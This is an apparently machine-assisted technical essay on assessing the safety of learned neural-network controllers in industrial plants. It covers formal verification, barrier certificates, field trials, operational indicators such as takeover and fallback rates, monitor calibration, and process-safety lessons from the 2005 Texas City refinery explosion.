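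All the benchmarks except the cart require proofs over at most 50 control steps. In the earlier cooling example, the water takes an hour to reach its limit after the fan stops. With one control step every ten seconds, that hour is 360 steps, so a 50-step proof would cover only about the first eight minutes, long before the water reached its limit.

The networks are also small, with at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. Since 2025, the tools have improved mainly in speed. JuliaReach cut the time for one proof from 40 minutes to 14, but the four tools proved, disproved and left undecided essentially the same cases as the year before. Sasaki and colleagues attribute some of the remaining difficulty to the repeated interaction between network and plant, which can make the calculated sets grow at every step.

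An older approach tries to limit the violations that a proof can't exclude. In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) trained a network to steer a robot around obstacles. They divided the possible positions into cells and calculated the set of positions the robot could reach from each one. Training penalised any overlap between these sets and the unsafe positions. They split cells near the obstacles further to get more precise results. The remaining overlap bounds the worst violation across the whole space.

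For a plant, such a bound could be "the water never exceeds 61 °C", one degree above the limit. This is stronger evidence than the maximum violation depth in a set of simulations, because it also covers runs that nobody simulated. The bound also stays valid after engineers use it in training, whereas a simulated violation count may not. Training could still produce a controller that exploits an error in the plant model.

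### Certificates without a time limit

The cooling water's range from 34 °C to 38 °C suggests a way to avoid counting steps. Since every state in the range leads to another state in the range, one step is enough to prove safety for all time. Barrier functions extend this idea to more complicated safe sets. A barrier function B is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the controller has to satisfy

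dB/dt ≥ −α × B

With B = 60 − T and α = 0.1 per minute, the water may warm by at most 1 K a minute at 50 °C, by 0.1 K a minute at 59 °C and not at all at 60 °C. If every action meets this condition, water that starts below the limit stays below it.

A smaller α makes the controller more cautious. With α = 0.1, the controller could not let water at 30 °C warm by 4 K a minute, although this would be harmless so far from the limit. With α = 0.2, it could.

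A Lyapunov function proves that the plant settles at its target. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and falls over time. If the heat load stays at 3 K a minute, the small controller brings the water to 36 °C, halving the remaining error every minute. The function (T − 36)² therefore falls to a quarter of its value each minute. This proves that the controller meets the functional requirement, and the barrier function proves that it also meets the safety requirement. Fink and colleagues consider both kinds of certificate attractive for tasks such as temperature control, but note that they remain difficult to construct for large networks.

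In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) build the barrier condition into the controller. If the network's proposed action meets all the constraints, the controller uses it. Otherwise, the final layer calculates candidate actions on the constraints' boundaries, discards any that break another constraint and picks the one closest to the proposed action. A second network adjusts α to the situation.

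In a simulation with three obstacles, an ordinary network trained with penalties broke a constraint in 2.7 per cent of test cases, while the new design never did. The new design's average cost was 226, compared with 379 for the better of two conventional safety filters with a fixed α. Its cost varied considerably between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 95. The new design also broke no constraints in a second simulation, of an aircraft avoiding forbidden zones.

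The design guarantees that no violations occur, because the final layer enforces the same inequality that the researchers used to count them. Their absence confirms that the program works as intended but adds little evidence about a real machine. The proof assumes that the model is exact and that the barrier function is valid, meaning that in every state at least one permitted action meets the condition. Zhao and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the barrier function is valid for the obstacle simulation.

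That assumption could easily fail in a plant. If the water keeps warming for eight minutes after the fan reaches full speed, no fan speed can stop the warming at 59 °C. In that case, the function 60 − T is not a valid barrier, and engineers would need one that also depends on the rate of warming.

### The model, the input range and the specification

The main argument for proof is that it covers every case in the model, including combinations that no engineer would think to test. A proof has no sampling error within the model, so it can support claims that would otherwise take centuries of testing. It also doesn't depend on how often each situation occurs, as long as the situation lies within the proven range.

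A proof that a controller is safe for all time may not hold for the real plant if the plant model is wrong. If dirt reduces the fan's effect from 0.1 to 0.08 degrees a minute per percentage point, the cooling water can reach 40 °C instead of 38 °C. If the fan stops, the water can go from 38 °C to its 60 °C limit in five and a half minutes. Engineers can account for the dirt by proving a temperature range that holds for every fan effect between 0.08 and 0.1, but this range is wider, from 34 °C to 40 °C. A stopped fan needs a separate analysis, because no controller can cool the water without a working fan.

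The model used for verification also includes the people and equipment around the controller. One ARCH-COMP benchmark concerns a network that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. For one initial climb rate, the tools proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but the same network fails if the pilot makes the worst permitted choice. A plant model that assumes operators or valves always respond typically could produce a similarly favourable result.

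A proof for an input range of 20 °C to 25 °C in water temperature gives no information about the controller's behavior at 26 °C. Emergencies are likely to fall outside a range taken from normal operating records, so engineers should take the range from the hazard study, including the sensor errors in its accident scenarios. A wider range usually makes the proof harder, so they should report the volume of the input range that was proven alongside the verdict.

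A formal proof shows that a controller meets its specification, but the specification may differ from what the plant needs. A wrong limit, a missing negation or a swapped mode number can make a correct proof misleading. Engineers can catch some of these mistakes by running the verification tool on a faulty controller, such as one that never starts the fan, and checking that the proof fails.

A proof contains no failure frequencies, so it can't replace the demand calculation, but it can reduce the amount of testing. Suppose engineers prove that the controller causes no demands on the trip while all the equipment works, and that equipment faults occur 0.5 times a year. To stay within 0.1 demands a year, the controller may mishandle at most one fault in five. Fourteen clean tests, with faults drawn at random according to how often each occurs, would support that limit with 95 per cent confidence.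 Without the proof, supporting the limit of 0.1 demands a year with the same confidence would take 30 years of operation without a demand. This reduction in testing depends on the proof's model being accurate for normal operation, where the plant spends almost all its time.

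## Indicators measured during plant operation

Once a learned controller runs a real plant, its owner can measure effects that the simulator and the plant model left out, and count how often an operator, a filter or the protection system had to intervene. These counts are more directly related to harm than most results obtained before installation, but companies rarely publish them. A typical account of a working controller includes a figure for energy saved and a general assurance that the plant stayed safe.

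### Cooling systems

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google and its AI company DeepMind built to control data-centre cooling. Every five minutes, neural networks predict the effects of possible actions, and the system picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use among those that meet its safety constraints. The local control system then checks the action again. If a constraint is violated, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, and operators can take over at any time. The engineers also confined the controller to a narrow operating range at first, giving up some energy savings for safety.

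Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 to about 30 per cent. The baseline was performance before AI control, so the figure could include the effect of other changes made in the same period. Gamble and Gao do not report how many violations, automatic switches or takeovers occurred. Google's earlier system, which only advised operators, had a reported saving of 40 per cent. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics objected to that claim's lack of peer review and reproducibility.

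A later trial compared a similar controller with a stronger baseline, which engineers had tuned beforehand. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, held at a university and in a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller alternated daily with the baseline, a rule-based controller from Trane, which supplies building management systems. Across hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, energy savings were 9 per cent at the university and 13 per cent in the commercial building.

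The controller uses ten networks to predict energy use and 24 limited measurements over the next 15 minutes. It discards an action if

μ + σ > u

where μ is the networks' average prediction for a measurement, σ the spread between them and u the upper limit. With a limit of 45 °F, an average prediction of 44.5 °F and a spread of 0.8 °F, the controller would reject the action. A small spread is no guarantee, because all ten networks can share an error.

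The rule-based controller takes over if the learned one exceeds a limit by more than a set tolerance or finds no permitted action. Staff can also switch the learned controller off, and only a person can switch it back on. Luo and colleagues show how well the learned controller respected each limit at one site and call its record comparable to the rule-based controller's. They do not report how often the learned controller was overridden or switched off, or why. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the engineers worked with Trane to fix these limits during the project, so better compliance could partly reflect looser limits.

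*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this evidence as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds more generally that evidence from deployments lags behind the development of algorithms.

### Chemical and gas plants

At the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a learned controller sets two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes, because conventional control could not keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat. Yokogawa (2022), which supplied the controller, reports that the controller ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022 with essentially no human intervention. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it ran for almost a year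 in total, through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C, and used 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

The fullest account of the safeguards is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article that Yokogawa sponsored. Engineers trained the controller in a simulator. For six months, operators then reviewed its recommendations and entered those they accepted by hand. Once the controller took over the valves, it had to stay within fixed limits, the plant's alarms and interlocks remained active, and operators could switch it off. An ENEOS manager says operators did not take over manually in the first 840 hours, and all product met its specification. He also says the controller has run for more than four years without model-related problems.

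By the zero-failure bound, 840 hours without a takeover are consistent with a true rate of up to 31 takeovers a year. Four years without a demand on the protection system would be stronger evidence but still consistent with up to 0.75 demands a year, well above the 0.1 in the cooling example. Neither company has said that there were no demands, and the phrase "model-related problems" could leave out a demand that they blamed on a sensor. Yokogawa also claims that the controller improves safety by reducing operators' workload and errors, but gives no error counts from before or after its introduction.

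Yokogawa (2025) announced a second installation, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned controllers there jointly run a unit that uses amine, a liquid absorbent, to remove acid gases from natural gas. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* reports initial savings of 10 to 15 per cent in amine and steam and about 5 per cent in power. The engineers introduced the controllers in three phases, after training and evaluation in a simulator, and kept the plant's existing safety functions. The article reports fewer manual interventions but gives no number.

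| Site | Duration | Compared with | Reported benefit | Published safety figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Nine months of results | Performance before AI control | About 30% better cooling efficiency | None |
| University and commercial building | Three months each | Tuned rule-based controller | 9% and 13% less energy | Satisfaction of each limit, at one site |
| ENEOS Materials | 35 days, then over four years | Manual control | 40% less steam | No takeovers in 840 hours |
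| Aramco Fadhili | Not stated | Not stated | 10–15% less amine and steam, 5% less power | None |

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports a less favourable result. In a 90-day simulation, the learned controller had 18 per cent lower operating costs than a rule-based one and a smaller temperature deviation in the energy supply (0.9 K against 1.1 K). In three days of real operation, its costs were 4 per cent higher than the rule-based controller's and its temperature deviation was 3.5 K, while the rule-based controller's was still 1.1 K. Three days is too short for a precise comparison, but the simulator did not predict the change in ranking even though it was calibrated.

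### Calculating the indicators

A plant can calculate seven indicators from its operating records. Hours and years in the table refer to time when the learned controller is in control.

| Indicator | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time near a limit | Share of time within a chosen distance of the limit | Sensor drift can hide the approach |
| Alarm rate | Separate alarm events per 1,000 hours | A higher alarm set point lowers the count |
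| Takeover rate | Times operators switch the controller off, per 1,000 hours | Operators may trust it too much or too little |
| Fallback rate | Automatic switches to the conventional controller, per 1,000 hours | A lost connection counts the same as overheating |
| Correction rate | Share of proposed actions that a safety filter changes | The filter may itself be wrong |
| Demand rate | Demands on the protection system per year | A poor controller can go a year without one |
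| Distance from training data | Distance of current inputs from typical training inputs | A stuck sensor can look normal |

The demand rate is a direct input to the demand calculation, but the other indicators change sooner. In *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (2025), a learned controller tuned a particle accelerator. Beam losses rose gradually overnight without triggering an interlock, and about 30 minutes of retraining the next day brought them back close to zero. The time spent near the limit could have revealed this drift, while a count of interlock events would have stayed at zero.

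Recorded limit violations are a reliable indicator only if the sensor is accurate. Luo and colleagues describe a plant with an upper limit of 45 °F on the main supply thermometer, where the thermometers inside the chillers read 2 °F higher. The controller learned to ask the chillers for 47 °F, because the main thermometer would then show 45 °F. This saves energy and is harmless if the main thermometer is right. If it reads 2 °F too low, the water is at 47 °F, above the limit, but the records contain no violation. A separate thermometer that the controller doesn't use would reveal the error.

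Alarm counts need a rule for repeated alarms. If the cooling water temperature hovers around its 45 °C alarm point, it may set off ten alarms in five minutes, all from one event. Counting all ten would make a brief fluctuation look worse than a steady climb to 54 °C, which sets off only one alarm.

### Takeovers and fallbacks

A takeover shows that an operator was worried, not necessarily that the plant was in danger. During the 35-day test at ENEOS, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the controller because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't expected, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. The official count of takeovers is zero, so none of these calls led to one. Staff now describe the controller as 100 per cent reliable, and operators who trust it that much might also be slow to stop it when they should. A record of every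 request to stop the controller, with the reason and what the plant did next, would be more informative than the count of takeovers.

Operators can also reject controllers that perform well on other indicators. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes learned controllers that have run in car factories since 2023. For six months at one factory, the developers disabled a check meant to select controllers that operators would trust. Operators then overrode 23 per cent of the installed controllers, although all of these had met the targets for accuracy and product quality. The paper reports no safety incidents attributed to the learned controllers, but this result depends on how the factories investigate incidents and assign causes.

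Automatic fallbacks have more varied causes. *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024), by Phaidra, which sells learned controllers, lists sensor drift, a lost connection, wrongly configured limits and cyberattacks among the triggers. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, fallbacks also occurred when the limits contradicted one another and left no permitted action. A plant should therefore report fallbacks by cause, since ten lost connections in a month require a better network, while ten overheating events may require a different controller.

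A demand that occurs soon after a handover may have been caused by the previous controller. Suppose the learned controller lets the water warm to 52 °C, the conventional controller takes over, and the trip acts three minutes later. The demand would be logged against the conventional controller, although the learned one caused it. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each handover so that one controller's actions would not affect the other's energy figures. This is reasonable for energy, but for safety it would remove the demands that occur when the conventional controller takes over too late to prevent them. Engineers should instead look back from each demand over the plant's response time to find which controller caused it.

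### Corrections by a safety filter

Safety filters check each action and change those they classify as dangerous, which can be effective. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes cooling research in which training a network to imitate an existing controller and then correcting its actions led to far fewer temperature violations than using penalties in the reward. But the number of corrections is hard to interpret because it depends on both the controller and the filter. The table shows four hypothetical plants, each with 10,000 proposed actions.

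| Controller and filter | Dangerous actions proposed | Dangerous actions corrected | Harmless actions corrected | All corrections | Dangerous actions that reach the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good controller, good filter | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Poor controller, filter that misses danger | 500 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 490 |
| Poor controller, good filter | 500 | 495 | 5 | 500 | 5 |
| Good controller, overcautious filter | 10 | 10 | 490 | 500 | 0 |

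The plants in the first two rows have the same correction rate of 0.2 per cent, but one receives 490 dangerous actions and the other receives none. A rate of 5 per cent could result from a problem with the controller, as in the third row, or merely from an overcautious filter.

Engineers can tell these cases apart by replaying a random sample of actions in a simulator, including actions that the filter let through. They can also disconnect the filter from the plant, feed it actions known to be dangerous, and measure how many it catches. It would catch 2 per cent in the second row and 99 per cent in the third. The size of the corrections is also useful, since reducing a valve opening from 51 to 50 per cent is rarely as important as reducing it from 90 to 50.

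Some controllers need few corrections because they remove forbidden actions before making a choice. The one that Luo and colleagues tested does this with up to 100,000 candidate actions. Here, the share of candidates removed would be a closer equivalent to a count of corrections, and a rising share would indicate that the plant is running out of safe options. The building's own control system could still modify the chosen action, but the paper doesn't report how often it did.

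### Distance from the training data

Engineers can also monitor whether the controller is receiving inputs unlike those it learned from. A simple method measures each input in standard deviations from its training average. This can miss unusual combinations, so a better distance also uses the correlation ρ between inputs. For two inputs with standardised values z₁ and z₂, the Mahalanobis distance is

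d = √[(z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

Suppose the cooling water averaged 30 °C in training, with a standard deviation of 2 K, and the outdoor air averaged 20 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 K. The two temperatures usually rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.9. Water at 34 °C on a 30 °C day has a distance of 2.1. The same water temperature on a 10 °C day has a distance of 8.9 and may indicate a clogged cooling tower. Each reading is two standard deviations from its average in both cases, so checking each temperature separately would not distinguish the two days.

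The alarm threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed dangers. If engineers set it so that 1 per cent of normal readings exceed it, a monitor that checks every ten seconds will flag about 86 normal readings a day. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) proposes a fallback for a learned controller in a power network, based on a score for how uncertain the controller is because it lacks data. Engineers collect critical situations rather than normal readings, calculate the score for each and choose the threshold so that only a set share falls below it. With 200 critical situations and a share of 5 per cent, the fallback would miss ten. The method does not measure how often the fallback would miss kinds of danger absent from the collection, and engineers need to count false alarms separately.

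The familiarity of an input does not reliably indicate whether it is safe. For example, a thermometer stuck at a typical 30 °C keeps giving familiar readings while the water overheats. Luo and colleagues' system fills short gaps in the data with earlier readings, which is practical but can similarly hide changes in the plant during the gap.

Wear can also change how the plant responds without making the inputs unusual. If dirt weakens the fan by a fifth, as in the earlier example, then at 50 per cent speed it cools the water by 4 K a minute instead of the expected 5 K. Comparing each predicted temperature with the next measurement would reveal this 1 K error, so engineers should track prediction errors as well as the distance from the training data.

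### Calibrated predictions of danger

Some monitors predict the probability that the plant will soon pass a safety limit, which gives operators or a fallback controller time to act. Such a monitor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the plant passes the limit. For example, when it predicts a 10 per cent chance, the plant should pass the limit about one time in ten.

To check this, engineers group past predictions into bands and compare the average prediction in each band with the share of cases in which danger followed. A plot of the two is called a reliability diagram. Two indicators summarise the differences:

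Expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |pₖ − fₖ|

Maximum calibration error = largest |pₖ − fₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of predictions in band k, N the total number, pₖ the average prediction and fₖ the observed frequency. The table gives an example for a monitor that predicts whether the cooling water will reach its trip point.

| Predictions in band | Average predicted chance | Observed frequency | Difference |
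|---|---|---|---|
| 9,800 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 points |
| 150 | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| 50 | 30% | 60% | 30 points |

The expected calibration error is only 0.18 percentage points, because almost all the predictions come from quiet periods. The monitor underestimates the danger by half in the band that matters most, and only the maximum error shows this. Danger followed 58 of the 10,000 predictions, so a monitor that always predicted 0.58 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but would never warn anyone. Engineers therefore also need to count the dangerous situations that the monitor failed to flag.

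*How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023) is an early study of such predictions for controllers that work from camera images. It predicted whether a simulated racing car would stay on its track and whether a pole balanced on a cart would stay upright. The raw predictions were often overconfident, so the researchers corrected them by comparing predictions with outcomes on separate data. For one network that predicted 100 steps ahead in the racing task, this reduced the expected calibration error from 11.6 to 1.2 percentage points.

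They also calculated an error bound for each band with conformal prediction, which derives guarantees from the ranking of past errors. They drew many random samples from a band, measured the calibration error in each and sorted the errors. With 99 samples, the bound is the 95th smallest error, and a new sample's error should fall within it with 95 per cent probability. In tests, the bounds held in 97.7 per cent of cases for the car and 95.9 per cent for the pole. The average bound for the car was 9 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a danger of one in a thousand from one in twenty.

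Mao and colleagues arranged their training and test data so that half the situations were unsafe. A monitor trained on such data would overestimate the risk in a plant where unsafe situations are rare. If only one situation in a thousand were unsafe, a prediction of 10 per cent would correspond to a real chance of about 0.01 per cent, even if safe and unsafe situations each looked the same as in the training data. The monitor would raise many false alarms until engineers recalibrated it on data in which unsafe situations were as rare as in the plant.

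Conformal guarantees usually assume independent data, but plant readings taken ten seconds apart are nearly identical. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) uses conformal methods before operation begins, to decide whether to approve a learned controller, reject it, or abstain and use a conventional one. It reports 4.4 per cent false approvals on papermaking and the Tennessee Eastman process, but leaves recalibration during operation and guarantees for data that are dependent over time to future work.

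When a fallback acts on these predictions, operators also can't tell whether the predictions were right, because with any back-up controller they can't observe what would have happened without it. A plant can collect some of the missing evidence by running the monitor at first with its alarms disconnected from the controls.

### Short trials, close supervision and a changing plant

A short trial contains few of the events that a hazard study covers. If equipment faults occur once every two years on average, a 35-day trial has a 95 per cent chance of containing none, and a three-month trial has an 88 per cent chance. The ENEOS controller's first 35 days were all in winter, and Luo and colleagues ran each trial in a season of changing temperatures. They found smaller savings at high temperatures and loads, when the equipment had little spare capacity. A cooling failure also leaves less time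 to react in those conditions, so a plant should report how many hours and faults its records contain for each kind of condition.

Trials also tend to have better supervision than normal operation, so the demand rate measured in a trial can be too low. Suppose a controller lets the plant drift towards a trip ten times a year. Engineers who watch a trial closely might correct nine of these drifts, leaving one demand a year on the trip system. If operators with other duties later correct only five, the demand rate rises to five a year with the same controller. Counting the corrected drifts as well as those that reached the trip would avoid this error.

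If a plant retrains its controller, the operating records may cover several different networks. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day, so their three months of results are evidence about the training procedure and a long series of networks, none with more than a day of records. In the car factories, developers retrained 3.2 times per product per quarter. Of the new models, 78 per cent passed a test on past data and 22 per cent failed, so retraining doesn't reliably produce an acceptable controller. If every model that passed went into service, each ran for about five weeks, or 875 hours. Running that long without a failure shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 30 a year.

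A long operating record may cover more than one version of a controller. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the ENEOS controller could remain in use after modifications to the plant. It later reported that a new version with higher stability began operating in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Both statements can be true if the old version would still have worked, but then the four-year record doesn't come from a single fixed network.

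Tests after retraining can justify keeping some of the evidence collected before it. Early networks in the cooling trials predicted energy use well but ignored the controller's actions, because the rule-based controller had rarely varied them in the training data. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote tests based on known relationships, such as how energy use should change when one chiller runs instead of two. They used the average error on these tests as the main criterion for installing a new network. A network can have a low average error and still get one relationship badly wrong, so a plant should also set a maximum error for each test that concerns safety.

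Replaying recorded inputs through the old and new networks is another way to compare them. If their valve settings never differ by more than one percentage point, the old records remain fairly relevant to the conditions replayed. If the settings differ widely near a limit, the count of clean hours near that limit should restart from zero.

The plant can change even when the network does not. Dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, cleaning restores it at once, and recalibrating a sensor can shift its readings overnight. Luo and colleagues observed such a jump in the chillers' temperature readings. Engineers should record every retraining, repair, recalibration and change of limits, and calculate the indicators separately for each period between these events. Shorter periods make the rates less precise, but a rate pooled over four years could hide a recent rise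 in fallbacks if there were few in the first three.

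## What major accidents taught about safety indicators

Learned controllers have too short an operating record to show which indicators warn of a major accident, but the process industry has a much longer one. The explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery on 23 March 2005 changed the industry's choice of indicators more than any other accident. It killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) published its final report on the explosion two years later.

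### How the tower overfilled

CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes the restart of a 52-metre distillation tower after a month of maintenance. An operator closed the valve that should have let liquid out of the bottom, probably because of a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full. The crew then pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without draining any. The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top, and its weight forced open the relief valves, which sent it to a drum with an open vent stack. The drum overfilled, and liquid shot out of the stack. The vapour ignited, most likely when a diesel pickup truck backfired. Everyone killed was a contractor working in or near trailers close to the drum.

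The crew did not know the tower was filling up. Its level transmitter covered only a 1.5 m span near the bottom, so it could not show a level above 2.7 m.

| Time | Level shown | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% (2.64 m) | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% (2.56 m) | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% (2.44 m) | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% (2.41 m) | 48 m |

Once liquid completely covered the transmitter, the reading depended on the liquid's density rather than its height. The liquid became less dense as the furnace heated it, so the reading fell while the tower filled. The operator at the control board thought the falling reading was normal because the level usually dropped as the tower warmed up.

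### The injury rate and the warnings

BP judged safety at the refinery largely by its rate of personal injuries:

Injury rate = recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000 / hours worked

The 200,000 hours equal a year's work by 100 full-time employees. BP counted each death as one injury, so a death raised the rate by the same amount as a cut that needed stitches.

The recordable injury rate barely reflects the risk of an explosion. Suppose a refinery with 1,800 workers has 18 recordable injuries a year, a rate of 1.0 per 100 workers. If an explosion that harms 195 people is expected once in a thousand years, it adds an average of 0.01 to the rate. Doubling the risk of an explosion would add another 0.01, while preventing two falls a year with better handrails would subtract 0.11, so a manager could lower the injury rate even as the risk of an explosion doubled.

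An independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined BP's five US refineries after the explosion. According to Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, the panel found that BP had greatly improved personal safety and had mistaken this for acceptable process safety. CSB similarly found that the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, focused on sites with high injury rates, which drew attention away from rarer, catastrophic accidents.

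More relevant evidence was available. In earlier years, eight serious incidents had released flammable material from the same vent stack, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most start-ups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated these events. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) adds that BP sometimes collected data that could have served as process safety indicators but did not use that data systematically.

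### The false level reading

Tracking the tower level instead of injuries would have corrected BP's choice of indicator, but the level reading was also wrong. Hazard analysis can identify the right quantity to track, but only independent measurements and tests can show whether an instrument measures it correctly.

The tower had two other means of checking the level, and neither worked. The sight glass, a window for viewing the liquid, had been too dirty to read for years. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded at 2.4 m but did not. The transmitter's alarm did sound at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion. Crews routinely filled the tower past that alarm's set point during start-up, so the alarm did not signal anything unusual.

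The flow readings could have shown that the displayed level was wrong. About 20,000 barrels of liquid a day were flowing into the tower, which was 3.8 m across. A faulty meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day flowing out, when the true outflow was close to zero. Even with the false outflow reading, the level should have risen by about 9 m an hour. By 11:16, 85 minutes after the restart, a rough calculation would have put the level at about 16 m, six times the displayed level. The CSB criticised the control screen for not making the imbalance between inflow and outflow clear.

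Supervisors knew that the transmitter needed repair but postponed the work until after the start-up for lack of time. When technicians began to test the alarms, a supervisor told them there was no time to continue. He then initialled the start-up procedure to confirm that the checks were complete, so an indicator based on signatures would have recorded full compliance.

### Paired indicators for each safeguard

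HSE's guide to process safety indicators appeared a year after Texas City but grew out of earlier incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. CSB found that BP had not applied the lessons of Grangemouth at Texas City.

HSE calls its approach "dual assurance". Managers list the ways a major accident could happen and the safeguards against each. For every important safeguard, they state what success looks like and choose a lagging indicator that shows whether the safeguard achieves it. They then choose one or two leading indicators for the activities on which success depends. In the guide's example of a chemical storage site, the set for instruments and alarms is:

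| Type | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Lagging | Number of safety-critical instruments and alarms that fail to work as designed, in use or in a test |
| Leading | Percentage of their functional tests completed on schedule |
| Leading | Percentage of repairs to them completed on schedule |

The repair indicator is relevant to Texas City, where the transmitter's repair was overdue when the unit started. HSE wants senior management, rather than the person whose work is being measured, to set a tolerance for each leading indicator, such as no more than 5 per cent of repairs overdue. It also wants someone to follow up every breach.

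The leading and lagging indicators in each pair are meant to check each other. If the leading indicators show good results but the lagging one shows poor results, HSE concludes that the safeguard probably doesn't work as intended. If the leading indicators show poor results but the lagging one shows good results, it concludes that the leading indicators are probably too remote from what keeps the plant safe.

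That second conclusion can be dangerous. Suppose 5 of a plant's 100 alarms are dead. If technicians test all 100, they find five failures. If they test only 20, they find one on average, so the lagging indicator improves because the leading one got worse. Managers who followed HSE's rule might decide that the test schedule was unimportant. Reporting failures per 100 tests would avoid this problem, because the expected figure is five in both cases, provided that technicians choose the alarms at random.

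HSE's guide also blurs the line between leading and lagging indicators. It classes the number of alarms that fail a test as lagging, but for inspection and maintenance it classes the percentage of equipment that passes a test as leading. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2009 that HSE and the Baker panel used the two terms inconsistently, and that whether an indicator shows how well the safeguards are working matters more than whether it is called leading or lagging.

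Others define the terms by timing, so that a leading indicator changes before the level of safety does and a lagging one changes afterwards. This definition helps people judge whether there is still time to act, but the same indicator can be leading or lagging depending on which event it is compared with. For example, a test that finds a dead alarm comes after the alarm has deteriorated but before any explosion the alarm should have prevented. Hopkins's point is more useful for choosing indicators, while timing matters when deciding how quickly someone must respond to them.

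### The four tiers of RP 754

In 2007, the CSB asked API and the United Steelworkers union to develop a national standard for process safety indicators. API published the first edition of that standard, RP 754, in 2010. Events at a refinery like Texas City illustrate its four tiers.

| Tier | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An explosion that kills workers | Public reporting |
| 2 | A release of flammable liquid too small for Tier 1 | Public reporting |
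| 3 | Liquid above the tower's safe operating limit during start-up | Within the plant |
| 4 | Alarm tests missed before start-up | Within the plant |

API says that the fourth and current edition adjusts the cost thresholds for Tiers 1 and 2 for inflation and improves how companies assess the hazard of releases that do not ignite. These changes can alter the number of events counted even if safety stays the same. If a threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000, for example, a fire that cost $120,000 would no longer qualify on cost alone. Keeping the threshold fixed would also distort the trend, because inflation would raise the cost of smaller and smaller fires above it. A plant that compares its counts across editions should therefore reclassify the old events under the new rules.

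Many chemical and oil companies used an earlier American measure for more than 15 years, but according to the National Academies, it never became an accepted benchmark. One reason was that companies doubted its table of threshold quantities, which did not represent equal risks for different chemicals.

Under RP 754, only Tiers 1 and 2 are suitable for comparing companies, because Tiers 3 and 4 depend on each plant's equipment and procedures. As a result, the public mostly sees data on harm and losses, while companies keep the earlier warning signs internal. A demand that a learned controller places on a trip would usually be a Tier 3 event, so a company could follow the standard fully without ever publishing its demand rate.

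The standard's own history includes a misleading indicator, the number of closed recommendations, which does not show whether each was carried out as requested. AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) reports CSB's statement that 25 of its 26 recommendations after the explosion had been successfully closed. One of the 25 was the request for RP 754. CSB had wanted the drafting committee to include members from regulators, environmental groups and local communities. The committee had none, but CSB closed the recommendation as an "acceptable alternative action".

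### Marszal's two ratios

Control Global's *Getting back to the user group meeting* (2007) reports a talk in which Edward Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis proposed a way to monitor safeguards. He wanted indicators that relate to major losses, are clearly defined, change often enough to measure and do not rely on subjective reports. Near-miss reports do not meet the last criterion, because a high number may mean either that the plant is dangerous or that people there report conscientiously.

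Marszal's model of an accident begins with an initiating event, after which one or more safeguards fail. He proposed a ratio for each part:

Scaled demand rate = actual demand rate / expected demand rate

Scaled unavailability = actual unavailability / target unavailability

Unavailability is the fraction of time a safeguard cannot work because it has failed or been bypassed. The expected and target values come from the plant's layer of protection analysis. A ratio above 1 means the plant is less safe than assumed in that analysis.

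In the earlier cooling example, the tolerated rate was 0.1 demands a year on a trip that was unavailable 1 per cent of the time. If the learned controller causes 0.5 demands a year and the trip is unavailable 2 per cent of the time, or about 175 hours a year, the ratios are 5 and 2. Their product is 10, so the estimated frequency of hazardous events is ten times the planned frequency. The real increase could be greater if staff bypasses of the trip and demands on it both occur mainly during start-ups.

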